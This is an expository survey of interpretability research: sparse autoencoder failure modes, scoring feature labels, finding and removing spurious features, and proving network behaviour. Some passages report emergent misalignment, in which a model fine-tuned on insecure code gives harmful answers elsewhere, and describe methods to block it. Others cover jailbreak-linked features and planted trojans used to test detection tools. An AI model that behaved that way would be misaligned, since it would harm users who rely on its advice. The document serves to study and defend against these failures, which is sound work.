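*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which sparse autoencoders with the same data and settings, but different random starting values, learned different sets of features. The columns of each dictionary together covered much the same space, but that space can be divided up in many ways. This suggests that sparse features are not simply the network's own units, since training on the same activations should then give the same features each time.

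Training can even favour a division that people wouldn't want. Suppose the bird network represents "water bird" by a direction *u* and "goose" by a perpendicular direction *v*, both of length 1. A gull produces the activations *u*, and a goose, which is both a water bird and a goose, produces *u* + *v*. Two dictionaries can rebuild these activations perfectly:

| Columns of the dictionary | Entries for the gull | Entries for the goose | Penalty for the goose |
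|---|---|---|---|
| *u* and *v* | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| *u* and (*u* + *v*)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

The penalty is the sum of the entries, and training pushes it down. Both dictionaries have a penalty of 1 for the gull, but the second has a lower penalty for the goose, so training favors the second. In that dictionary, the column *u* is active on gulls and ducks but zero on every goose, because the goose column already supplies what *u* would add. Researchers call this feature absorption. A sparse autoencoder that limits the number of active entries, rather than their sum, has the same bias, because the second dictionary represents the goose with one entry instead of two.

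Someone who looked at the photographs on which the first column is most active would see gulls and ducks and label the column "water bird". If geese were 1% of the water birds in the training photographs, the label would be right for the other 99%. But the feature would miss every water bird in the farmer's field, where they are all geese.

The network correctly represents geese as water birds, and a probe along *u* would give 1 for both the gull and the goose. The error is in the dictionary, so this is a case where a probe can transfer better than a sparse feature.

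A dictionary may also split one concept among several columns, each active only in some contexts. A larger dictionary might replace a "water bird" column with separate columns for gulls in flight, ducks on ponds and swans near reeds. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that this feature splitting partly explains their results. It would account for what happened when they added more features, because columns for the contexts in SQuAD would improve the score on SQuAD but would not help with questions in an unfamiliar form.

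### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

The usual way of labelling features makes these gaps hard to see. If a feature is active on 5,000 photographs and someone names it after looking at the 20 that activate it most strongly, that person has seen 0.4% of the cases in which it is active and none of the cases in which it should have been active but wasn't.

Researchers often score the labels they give to features. They mark words in a set of passages, some where the feature is active and some where it isn't, and ask a language model to use the label to identify the correct marks. They report the result as an AUROC, and a high score means the label predicts when the feature will be active.

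Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how informative automated interpretability scores are by computing them for networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and replaced all the parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations, took 100 random features from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the labels.

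For the largest model, the scores for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped across the layers. The difference was clearer in the smallest models, where the scrambled versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced every occurrence of a word with fresh random noise. Labels for that version scored close to chance, which shows that the test doesn't produce high scores for every model.

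A network with random weights has no concepts, but it treats the same word in a similar way each time. Words are also sparse, since any one of them is absent from most sentences. A feature that is active only on the word "duck" is therefore easy to label as "water bird", and the label will predict its activity very well. But the feature will also be active when "duck" is a verb, as in "duck under a beam".

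To see whether this was happening, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different words. A feature with all its activation on one word has an entropy of zero, and one with its activation split equally among eight words has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. It tended to be lower in the scrambled models and didn't rise in the same way.

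So the trained and scrambled models had different features, but the label scores didn't reflect the difference. The experiment shows that a label can predict a feature's activity on ordinary text even when the feature has nothing to do with what the network learned. It doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such score with the score from a scrambled network. That would be a useful check, but it doesn't test the label on a different kind of text either.

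### When the dictionary no longer fits the activations

A dictionary's columns come from activations on the training data. If new inputs produce activations in other directions, even a dictionary with good columns will describe them badly.

Lim and colleagues give a way to measure this. Take the activations *h* on some kind of input and average the products of every pair of their coordinates, which gives the matrix

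M = E[hhᵀ]

The main eigenvectors of *M* are the directions in which the activations are largest. Lim and colleagues keep the top *r* of these and call the space they span the active subspace. They do something similar with the dictionary, keeping the *r* directions that account for most of its columns. Let Π_new and Π_dict be the matrices that project a vector onto these two subspaces. The faithfulness gap is the distance between them:

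Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero if the subspaces are the same and √(2r) if they are perpendicular.

"Active" here refers to the size of the activations, not their effect on the output. Lim and colleagues call these the directions the model actively uses, but they acknowledge, in describing one experiment, that the largest directions need not be the ones that matter to the output. The water bird detector could have large activations that no later layer uses.

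They prove two bounds. The first says that the active subspace can't move far if *M* changes little:

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ (2/γ_old) ‖M_new − M_old‖

Here γ_old is the difference between the *r*-th and (*r*+1)-th eigenvalues of M_old. If the two are nearly equal, a tiny change in the data can swap one direction for another, and the bound becomes very loose.

The second bound concerns how much of the activations the dictionary's subspace misses. Some loss is unavoidable with only *r* directions. The excess, meaning the loss beyond that minimum, satisfies

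(γ_new/2) Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ_max − λ_min)/2) Δ²

where γ_new is the same kind of difference for M_new, and λ_max and λ_min are its largest and smallest eigenvalues. As long as γ_new is above zero, a gap always costs something, and the cost is at most proportional to the square of the gap.

A two-dimensional case with *r* = 1 illustrates both bounds. Suppose the old activations have an average squared size of 4 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular one, and the dictionary's single direction follows the larger. On new inputs, the whole pattern turns by 30°. The gap is √2 × sin 30°, or about 0.71. The loss on the new inputs would be 1 with the best direction but is 1.75 with the old one, so the excess is 0.75. The second bound is exact, with both sides equal to (3/2) × 0.5 = 0.75. The first bound is much less useful because it only limits the gap to 1.41, which is the largest gap possible.

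Lim and colleagues measured the gap for GPT-2 and a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, using 64 directions, which made the largest possible gap 11.3. The GPT-2 transcoder had a gap of 5.9 on the kind of text it was trained on. This rose to 6.2 on newer web pages, 9.8 on financial filings and 10.0 on HaluEval, a set of prompts meant to make models invent facts. The sparse autoencoder's gap was already 9.8 on familiar text and rose only to about 11, so a large gap for the autoencoder is weak evidence that the inputs have changed.

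### Repairing the dictionary

Lim and colleagues also propose a repair, which needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new inputs. It leaves the encoder alone, so the same features are active on an input, with the same strengths, before and after. Only the directions in the dictionary change:

1. Rotate the dictionary's main subspace onto the new active subspace, choosing the rotation that keeps the columns as close as possible to where they were.
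2. Adjust the columns so that they rebuild the new activations well, with penalties for leaving the new subspace or moving far from the rotated columns.

To test whether this makes explanations more faithful, they removed the 32 most important features for each prediction and measured how much the target word's score fell. They then divided the fall by the difference between the score with all the features and the score with none. For example, if the word scores 10 with all the features, 2 with none and 4 without the top 32, the result is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. The result can exceed 1 because some of the remaining features may lower the word's score.

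They also replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured the change in loss, which should be close to zero. The first six rows are for transcoders and the last is for a public sparse autoencoder.

| Model and new text | Causal score before | Causal score after | Loss change before | Loss change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, newer web pages | 1.017 | 1.494 | 0.0281 | 0.0167 |
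| GPT-2, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.618 | 0.0201 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2, HaluEval | 0.737 | 0.963 | 0.0473 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B, newer web pages | 1.091 | 1.354 | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.652 | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
| Pythia-1.4B, HaluEval | 1.021 | 1.693 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

In all six transcoder tests, the repaired dictionary had a higher causal score than every alternative, including a dictionary retrained from scratch on 100 million tokens of the new text. Retraining took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and four hours for Pythia, while the repair took 0.5 and 2.9 seconds, respectively. These times exclude the search for good settings, which Lim and colleagues ran separately for each kind of text, using causal scores on examples kept separate from the test.

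The improvement for Llama is very small, and it is the only result for a model of that size. It is also unclear how much damage there was to repair. The unrepaired GPT-2 transcoder had a causal score of 1.011 on fresh text of the familiar kind, 1.017 on web pages and 1.025 on filings, so its score declined only on HaluEval. The unrepaired Pythia transcoder scored 0.746 on familiar text and higher on all three kinds of new text. Scores on different prompts aren't strictly comparable, but these suggest that the repair does something other than undo the effects of a shift. The repair also raised the causal scores on familiar text.

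The gap turns out to be a poor guide to the causal score. Lim and colleagues tried each step alone on the GPT-2 transcoder with HaluEval:

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Adjustment only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the explanation much less faithful by this measure. The rotated columns covered the right subspace but no longer suited the activations that the unchanged encoder assigned to them. Rotation doesn't always have this effect. Lim and colleagues settled on rotation alone for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, where it raised the HaluEval score from 1.13 to 1.30. The bounds are correct, but they concern how much of the activations a subspace can hold and don't identify which features drive an answer.

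### Same activations, different effects

A second result bears more directly on what a sparse feature means. The encoder determines when the feature is active, and its column in the dictionary determines what it contributes to the output. People label features based on when they are active, but the repair changes only the dictionary column.

Lim and colleagues took a prompt whose correct next word was "American" and calculated how much each of three features of the GPT-2 transcoder directly raised the scores of 20 nationality words, compared with 10 unrelated words. A feature's direct contribution to a word is its activation times the dot product of its column with the word's output vector. Its class-specificity is its average contribution to the nationality words minus its average contribution to the unrelated words. For example, if the activation is 2 and the average dot product is 0.3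 for the nationality words and 0.5 for the unrelated words, the class-specificity is 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4, which means the feature favours the unrelated words.

The total for the three features was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 with the repaired one. The features were active on exactly the same inputs and to the same degree, but they pushed the model away from nationalities according to the original dictionary and towards them according to the repaired one. A label based on their activations would have been the same in both cases.

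This example exaggerates the problem, because Lim and colleagues chose the three features by their effect in the repaired dictionary. In a fairer test, they chose features with the original dictionary on familiar text and then followed them on new HaluEval prompts. Most effects persisted after the repair. The direct contributions kept the same sign in 93% to 96% of cases, and average class-specificity rose slightly, from 1.31 to 1.39 for nationalities, from 1.68 to 1.72 for first names and from 1.18 to 1.27 for professions. Lim and colleagues caution that keeping a feature's activations doesn't ensure that its meaning or causal effect stays the same.

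The repair does not help the farmer match a sparse feature to "water bird", because the match depends on the feature's activations, which the repair leaves unchanged. A feature that is zero on geese will stay zero on them. If the detector relies on water, a more faithful dictionary will describe that reliance more accurately, but the detector will still misclassify the woodpecker beside the lake.

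### Counting active features as a warning

Suresh and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to activate more of a sparse autoencoder's features than familiar ones. The number of active features might therefore show when to stop trusting them, even if the autoencoder can't guarantee that they keep their meaning.

Their cleanest test uses a small model with 25 million parameters. They trained it on short children's stories written by another language model, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then introduced typos. The number of different features active in one of its middle layers rose almost in proportion to the share of words with a typo. When every word had a typo, the number was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

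A similar rise appeared in Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with typos in only 5% of the words. The Llama result is harder to interpret because the model processes text in pieces longer than one character, and a misspelled word often breaks into more of them, which could raise the count by itself. The small model processes one character at a time, so a typo doesn't change the number of pieces.

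Suresh and colleagues combine two warning signs into what they call an energy score. For activations *x* with sparse entries zᵢ, it is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first part is the reconstruction error divided by its usual size *s*. The second adds up the active features, giving more weight to those that are rarely active. A feature that was active on a fraction pᵢ = 0.001 of the training examples has a weight of about 6.9, while one that was active on half of them has a weight of zero.

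The score separates groups better than it separates individual texts. In the small model, its average was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words, an increase of about 8%. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped a good deal with the training data's scores. The score had almost no correlation with the Mahalanobis distance (below 0.09), so the two might be worth using together.

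Suresh and colleagues extended the idea to jailbreaks. They took the 100 features in Llama that correlated best with jailbreak success, and found that successful jailbreak prompts activated 10.2 of them on average, while unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Some difference was bound to appear because they had chosen the features for that correlation, but successful prompts also activated more features overall.

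A rising count of active features can serve as a warning sign without anyone having to interpret the features, but only with some dictionaries. Many recent sparse autoencoders fix the number of active features, at 32 for example, so the count can't rise.

A normal number of active features doesn't always mean that the labels are reliable. In the dictionary where the goose feature has absorbed the role of the "water bird" feature for geese, a goose activates only the goose feature. A gull also activates one feature, so the count is the same even though the "water bird" feature misses the goose. The energy score might rise because the goose feature was rarely active in training. The farmer would then learn that the photograph was unusual, but not that the "water bird" feature had failed.

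## Finding and removing spurious features

The farmer could look for evidence that the detector relies on something other than water birds, rather than for a feature that is certain to track them. This is easier because a few clear cases are enough, and researchers who look inside models have often succeeded at it.

### A tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined an image classifier that did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They calculated how much each pixel contributed to an answer and drew the results as heatmaps. For some pictures of horses, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed until then. Cutting off the tag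 made the classifier much less likely to answer "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

That classifier was an older kind of model. A neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs ignored the tag and responded to the horse and rider, but it learned a different shortcut. The network needed square pictures, so the software padded the edges of the others. The padding on aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue, and the network learned to treat this as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. They found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups, and then confirmed it by changing the padding.

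### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

A heatmap shows where a model responds but not what it responds to there. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead use sparse features, which a person can inspect and remove one at a time. They call their method SHIFT and tested it on short biographies of professors and nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The method has five steps:

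1. Train a linear classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish the professors from the nurses.
2. Find the sparse features that contribute most to the classifier's answers.
3. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
4. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
5. Retrain the linear classifier on the same biographies, using activations from the altered model.

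The direct way to do the second step is to set each feature to zero in turn and measure how much the loss rises. That would take too long with so many features, so Marks and colleagues estimate the rise from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the feature's activation changes:

estimated rise = gradient × (0 − activation)

If a feature has an activation of 2 and the loss gradient is −0.3, setting the feature to zero should raise the loss by about −0.3 × (−2) = 0.6. The gradient can change as the activation changes, so the estimate uses the average gradient over ten points between zero and the actual activation.

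For Pythia-70M, a very small language model, this left 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They repeated the experiment with the larger Gemma 2. The table gives accuracy at identifying the profession, overall and for the worst of the four groups.

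| Classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Irrelevant features ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Ablated and retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The original Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. After ablation and retraining, its answers matched gender 52.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if gender made no difference.

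The choice of features mattered, since ablating 55 random sparse features left accuracy at 61.8%. Ablating 55 neurons raised it only to 75.5%, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced data.

Retraining on the same biased biographies helps, even though the labels still fit gender as well as they fit profession, because the model's activations now contain much less information about gender. The person in the third step was able to separate the two concepts by looking at passages from a large collection of ordinary text on which each feature was active. That collection presumably includes plenty of women who aren't nurses. SHIFT therefore relies on other text and human judgment to make a distinction that the training labels can't.

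### How hard the test was

Other researchers later repeated the Pythia experiment and found that most of the improvement came from features that respond to single words. A language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a vector, before combining them. Ablating only the 10 features at this stage gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for ablating all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% overall but only 58.5% on the worst group.

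Sparse features were unnecessary for this task. The same researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary probe on an early layer of Pythia. The probe scored 93.7% on the balanced data. A probe trained the same way on the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used scored 86.5%.

These results show that the test was easy, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Someone who knows that gender is the problem can write down most of the words that reveal it. Listing the words that distinguish a correct answer from one that merely pleases the reader would be much harder, and a method that only found features for single words would be of little use there.

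The test has nevertheless become a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *AdaptiveK* (2025) gives the score as

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on the desired concept − original accuracy)

Applying this formula to the Pythia results before retraining gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses the benchmark to compare ways of training autoencoders. But the benchmark selects features to ablate by how strongly they are associated with labels for the spurious concept, so nobody has to recognise them. It measures how cleanly a dictionary separates two concepts that researchers have already named, but the farmer needs to know whether someone inspecting the dictionary would notice that one of the concepts was a problem.

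### Graffiti on freight cars

Similar methods work on images. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied seven classes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Earlier work had reported spurious features for these classes. Photographs of freight cars, for example, often show graffiti. For each class, they took one picture containing the spurious feature and traced the most important sparse features from layer to layer. The network's "freight car" feature drew on three features from earlier layers, which they interpreted as graffiti, containers and wheels.

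They then ablated the graffiti feature, along with one spurious feature for each of the other six classes, and tested how well the network separated pictures showing only the spurious feature from pictures showing the real object. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. A method that analysed all the training pictures in each class reached 0.917, so removing one feature found in one picture gave about four-fifths of that method's improvement.

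A farmer who suspected that the bird detector relied on water could probably do something similar. The result is weaker evidence that a farmer who suspected nothing could find the problem, because Kim and colleagues started with classes and pictures in which they knew there was something to find.

### Keeping a model from learning the wrong thing

SHIFT changes a model after it has learned to rely on a spurious feature. Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced in 2025, instead makes it harder for a model to learn to rely on an unwanted concept. Researchers find a direction for the concept and remove it from the activations during fine-tuning.

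One use of removing spurious features is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated ones. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to questions about ethics or personal problems. This seems to involve a spurious correlation. The code in the original experiment read as if its writer were hiding the flaws, so each example combined a programming task with a malicious character. When the researchers presented the same code as teaching material, the wider misalignment didn't appear.

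In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) accept that ablating a concept can reduce such effects but raise two objections. First, someone has to know which concept to ablate, and emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it. Second, the model may need the concept for the task, in which case removing it makes the model worse.

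Their alternative is to fine-tune the model once and look for the strongest pattern in how its parameters changed. They describe that pattern by a pair of directions in each adjusted layer, *v* for what the layer reads and *u* for what it writes. They then discard the fine-tuned model and start again. At each step of the second run, they remove from the gradient *g* the part that would strengthen the pattern:

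g′ = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

The method preserves what the original model already knew but stops it from learning to rely more on the pattern. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, it removed all the measured misalignment while keeping 98% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth.

Nobody has to name the pattern in advance, but the method does assume that the spurious pattern changes the parameters much more than the task does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that *u* and *v* will then be close to the true spurious directions. If *R* is the size of the spurious push divided by the size of the task's average push, and the task's push is spread evenly over *r* directions, the agreement is at least

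1 − 2/(R√r) − noise

where 1 is perfect agreement and the noise shrinks as the training set grows. With *R* = 10 and *r* = 25, the agreement is at least 0.96 minus the noise. With *R* = 0.4 and the same *r*, the guarantee is zero or less, which is no guarantee at all.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a spurious correlation is surprising to the original model, and that surprising examples cause large changes. A malicious programmer in every example is surprising, but water behind water birds isn't surprising to a network already trained on many photographs of birds. They think the method should ignore natural correlations, but the farmer's problem is a natural correlation.

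*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) blocks known features, but it has run into a different difficulty. It compares a normal model with a misaligned one and selects sparse features that can both cause misalignment in the normal model and reduce it in the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty only when one of these features moves in the harmful direction. For example, if a feature normally has an activation of 1 and is harmful when higher, an activation of 1.5 adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the penalty, and an activation of 0.7 adds nothing.

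This cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data, with a 4.14% fall in performance on the intended task. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for much longer, the misalignment could return. Their evidence suggests that other features or layers had begun to produce it. Removing a spurious feature may therefore not have a lasting effect if further training still rewards what the feature did.

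Stopping fine-tuning early is a simpler remedy that may often be enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it avoided emergent misalignment completely in most cases, while keeping over 90% of task performance. Early stopping didn't work for bad medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and researchers couldn't separate it from learning the task.

### Which of two features a classifier will learn

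If two features fit the training labels equally well, a classifier must rely on one of them or on a mixture. In experiments on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, researchers tried to predict which feature classifiers would use. They trained classifiers on pairs such as Spanish computer code and English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. For this pair, the classifiers learned to distinguish Spanish from English rather than code from prose.

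After doing this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, they found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength *s*, so that

preference for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

The preference is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows A when the two features conflict. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 5, a classifier would typically favour the answer that fits the language by odds of e³ (the difference is 3), or about 20 to 1. When the researchers left out each pair and used the others to predict it, they correctly predicted the preferred feature 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

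For probes, a little algebra suggests where the strength comes from. Measure all activations from their overall average. Suppose a water bird shifts them by *a* and a land bird by −*a*, while a water background shifts them by *b* and a land background by −*b*. If the training photographs contain only water birds over water and land birds over land, their activations are *a* + *b* and −(*a* + *b*), so a simple probe points along *a* + *b*. A goose in a dry field has activations *a* − *b*, and the probe gives it a score of

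(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The feature that changes the activations more determines the probe's prediction. If *a* has length 1 and *b* has length 2, the goose scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies it as a land bird. This account roughly fits the measured strengths of probes, but it fits those of fine-tuned models less well.

Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest of the 37 features. In one test, a classifier that could have learned either emotional tone or lying labelled a passage by its flat tone, although every sentence in it was false. A lie detector trained on examples in which the lies also differ in style is therefore likely to learn the style.

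Training on a third combination, labelled by the intended feature, gave the right answer on the fourth in 69% of cases, but it usually failed when the spurious feature was much stronger than the intended one. For the farmer, this training might mean adding photographs of woodpeckers beside lakes and hoping the detector then gets geese in fields right.

These results warrant some caution because AI agents carried out much of the work, and the researcher who led it thinks the overall account is probably right but at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong. The strengths also cover only features that someone has thought to measure. The farmer could learn from them that the network is likely to rely on water over birds, but not that overcast skies are another feature to measure.

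### Signals that nobody suspects

The best evidence on what people miss comes from *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), in which the researchers added their own spurious signals to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. In one case, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate age from them. In others, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

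A network counted as relying on a signal if adding that signal to other pictures changed its answer to the class matched with that signal more than 85% of the time. Normal networks, trained for comparison, hardly responded to any of the signals. Comparing explanations of the two kinds of network could then show whether a method revealed the difference.

Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when the picture contained one, but they tended to do so even for networks that didn't rely on it, which would cause false alarms. Another method measures how much a network's answers depend on a concept the user supplies. When the researchers tested for each defect directly, this method detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for the defective and normal networks were too similar to reveal a problem.

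Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them received a warning about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on one:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Dependence on named concepts | 3 | 2 |
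| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful of the defective classifier, but without a warning no group clearly rejected it. Even with a warning, only the people who saw its dependence on named concepts clearly rejected it.

These methods are older and cruder than sparse features, so the result may not apply to them. The conclusion was also controversial at the time. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and argues that some may effectively detect unknown signals. More recent methods don't always require the user to supply a list. *UNMASK* (2026) first searches a dataset for attributes associated with particular labels, then tests which of them a text classifier relies on. The second step matters because a model may ignore many of the correlations in its training data.

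SHIFT has a similar advantage, since the person inspects whatever features the classifier uses and doesn't need to name a suspected spurious signal beforehand. But the published test made little use of this, because Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, on a dataset they had arranged so that gender was the spurious signal. They already knew what to look for, like people who received the warning in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

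### What is left after the removal

Suppose the farmer finds a water feature in the bird detector, ablates it, retrains the detector and gets an excellent score on photographs with balanced backgrounds. The score shows that the background no longer matters much, but it doesn't show that the detector now responds to birds. If the water birds in the test photographs still tend to appear under overcast skies, a detector that relies on the sky will score just as well.

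After SHIFT, the profession classifier matched one trained on balanced data, which shows that SHIFT removed nearly all the harm done by relying on gender. The balanced data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession, but the professions could still have differed in other ways. For example, both classifiers might treat the word "hospital" as a sign of a nurse and misclassify a professor of surgery. A test on balanced data can't reveal this unless the data is balanced for that attribute too.

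The conclusion also depends on the person's judgment of each feature. That judgment was very good for gender, where the 55 features Marks and colleagues chose by hand gave the same overall accuracy, 88.5%, as 55 chosen with the help of the balanced data. The right decision is less obvious for the "hospital" feature, since nurses do work in hospitals. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between people and tasks. Kim and colleagues found that features in the middle layers of vision transformers were often hard to interpret, such as one for the narrow space between two objects. A person can't easily tell whether a feature like that is relevant to freight cars.

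The person inspecting the features may also not see everything the model does. SHIFT shows only features whose estimated effect is above a threshold, so many small effects could add up to a large one without anyone inspecting them. Whatever the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in the model, and Marks and colleagues note that this part remains uninterpretable. Retraining can give it more weight. The profession classifier still passed its test, which suggests that little information about gender was left in that part, but the test did not measure other signals.

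### Measuring how much a search misses

A search for spurious features arguably doesn't need to be perfect if its miss rate is known. To estimate that rate, one team could plant spurious features in a set of models, and a second team could search for them without knowing what they were. The share that the second team missed would be the estimate.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) and *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) do something close to this, using trojans (another name for backdoors) to test interpretability tools. An early benchmark had 12 trojans, with triggers that included a small patch on the picture, a change of style and an ordinary object. Crowdworkers looked at the tools' images and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. They succeeded 49% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise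 the trigger, they recognised only about 42%. The 2024 competition produced a new record on the benchmark and added four secret trojans, which competitors had to identify without a list of options.

A high detection rate would be convincing only if many features had been planted. If a team found all 12 planted features, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still be 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. It would have to find 59 out of 59 to bring the limit below 5%.

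Even a low miss rate leaves a fair chance that a spurious feature remains. If a detector relies on 20 spurious features and a search has an independent 5% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeating the search helps only if it can find what the first search missed. Two people using the same feature dictionary would both overlook a feature that isn't in it.

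A team can also use its miss rate on planted spurious features to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose it misses 5% of the planted features and finds 19 that nobody planted. If natural features are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about 19/0.95 = 20, so one is left. If they are only half as easy to find, the team finds 47.5% of them, so there were about 19/0.475 = 40 and 21 are left. The results on the planted features are the same in both cases, so the team can't use them to determine which estimate is right.

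Natural features may be harder to find than planted ones. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* notes that trojans tend to be especially strong associations, and *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* treats finding them as a basic sanity check, since many real faults are probably unlike trojans. Adebayo and colleagues' results also show that a search would look much better if it were tested only on hospital tags than if it were tested on blurred backgrounds. Planting weaker and less visible features would make the estimate more realistic, and measures of feature strength might help researchers choose them.

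Still, the people who plant the features can plant only those they think of. A miss rate measured on water, horizons and overcast skies applies to spurious features of roughly that kind, but not to a regularity that neither team has a concept for, or one that the sparse autoencoder splits into hundreds of weak pieces. The rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes each missed feature causes. A search that finds 19 of 20 spurious features misses only 5% of them, but if the remaining one makes the detector fail on geese, the farmer's camera will still miss every goose in the field.

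## What formal proofs and safety arguments can guarantee

Unlike a search for spurious features, a mathematical proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody considered. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some small networks, and an explanation of how a network works can make the proof much shorter.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each one reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It has a single attention head, a component that forms a weighted average of information from the four numbers. The aim is to prove a lower limit *b* on the network's accuracy:

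E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here *t* is a list of four numbers, M(t) is the network's output and *l* is the right answer. The score *f* is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its average over all lists is the accuracy.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. With five numbers per list instead of four, it would take more than 64 times as many.

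Gross and colleagues found a shorter proof by working out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives each number roughly 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the list 40, 38, 12, 5, the 40 gets about 92% of the weight. For 40, 39, 39, 39, it gets only about 53%, so lists with close numbers are harder.

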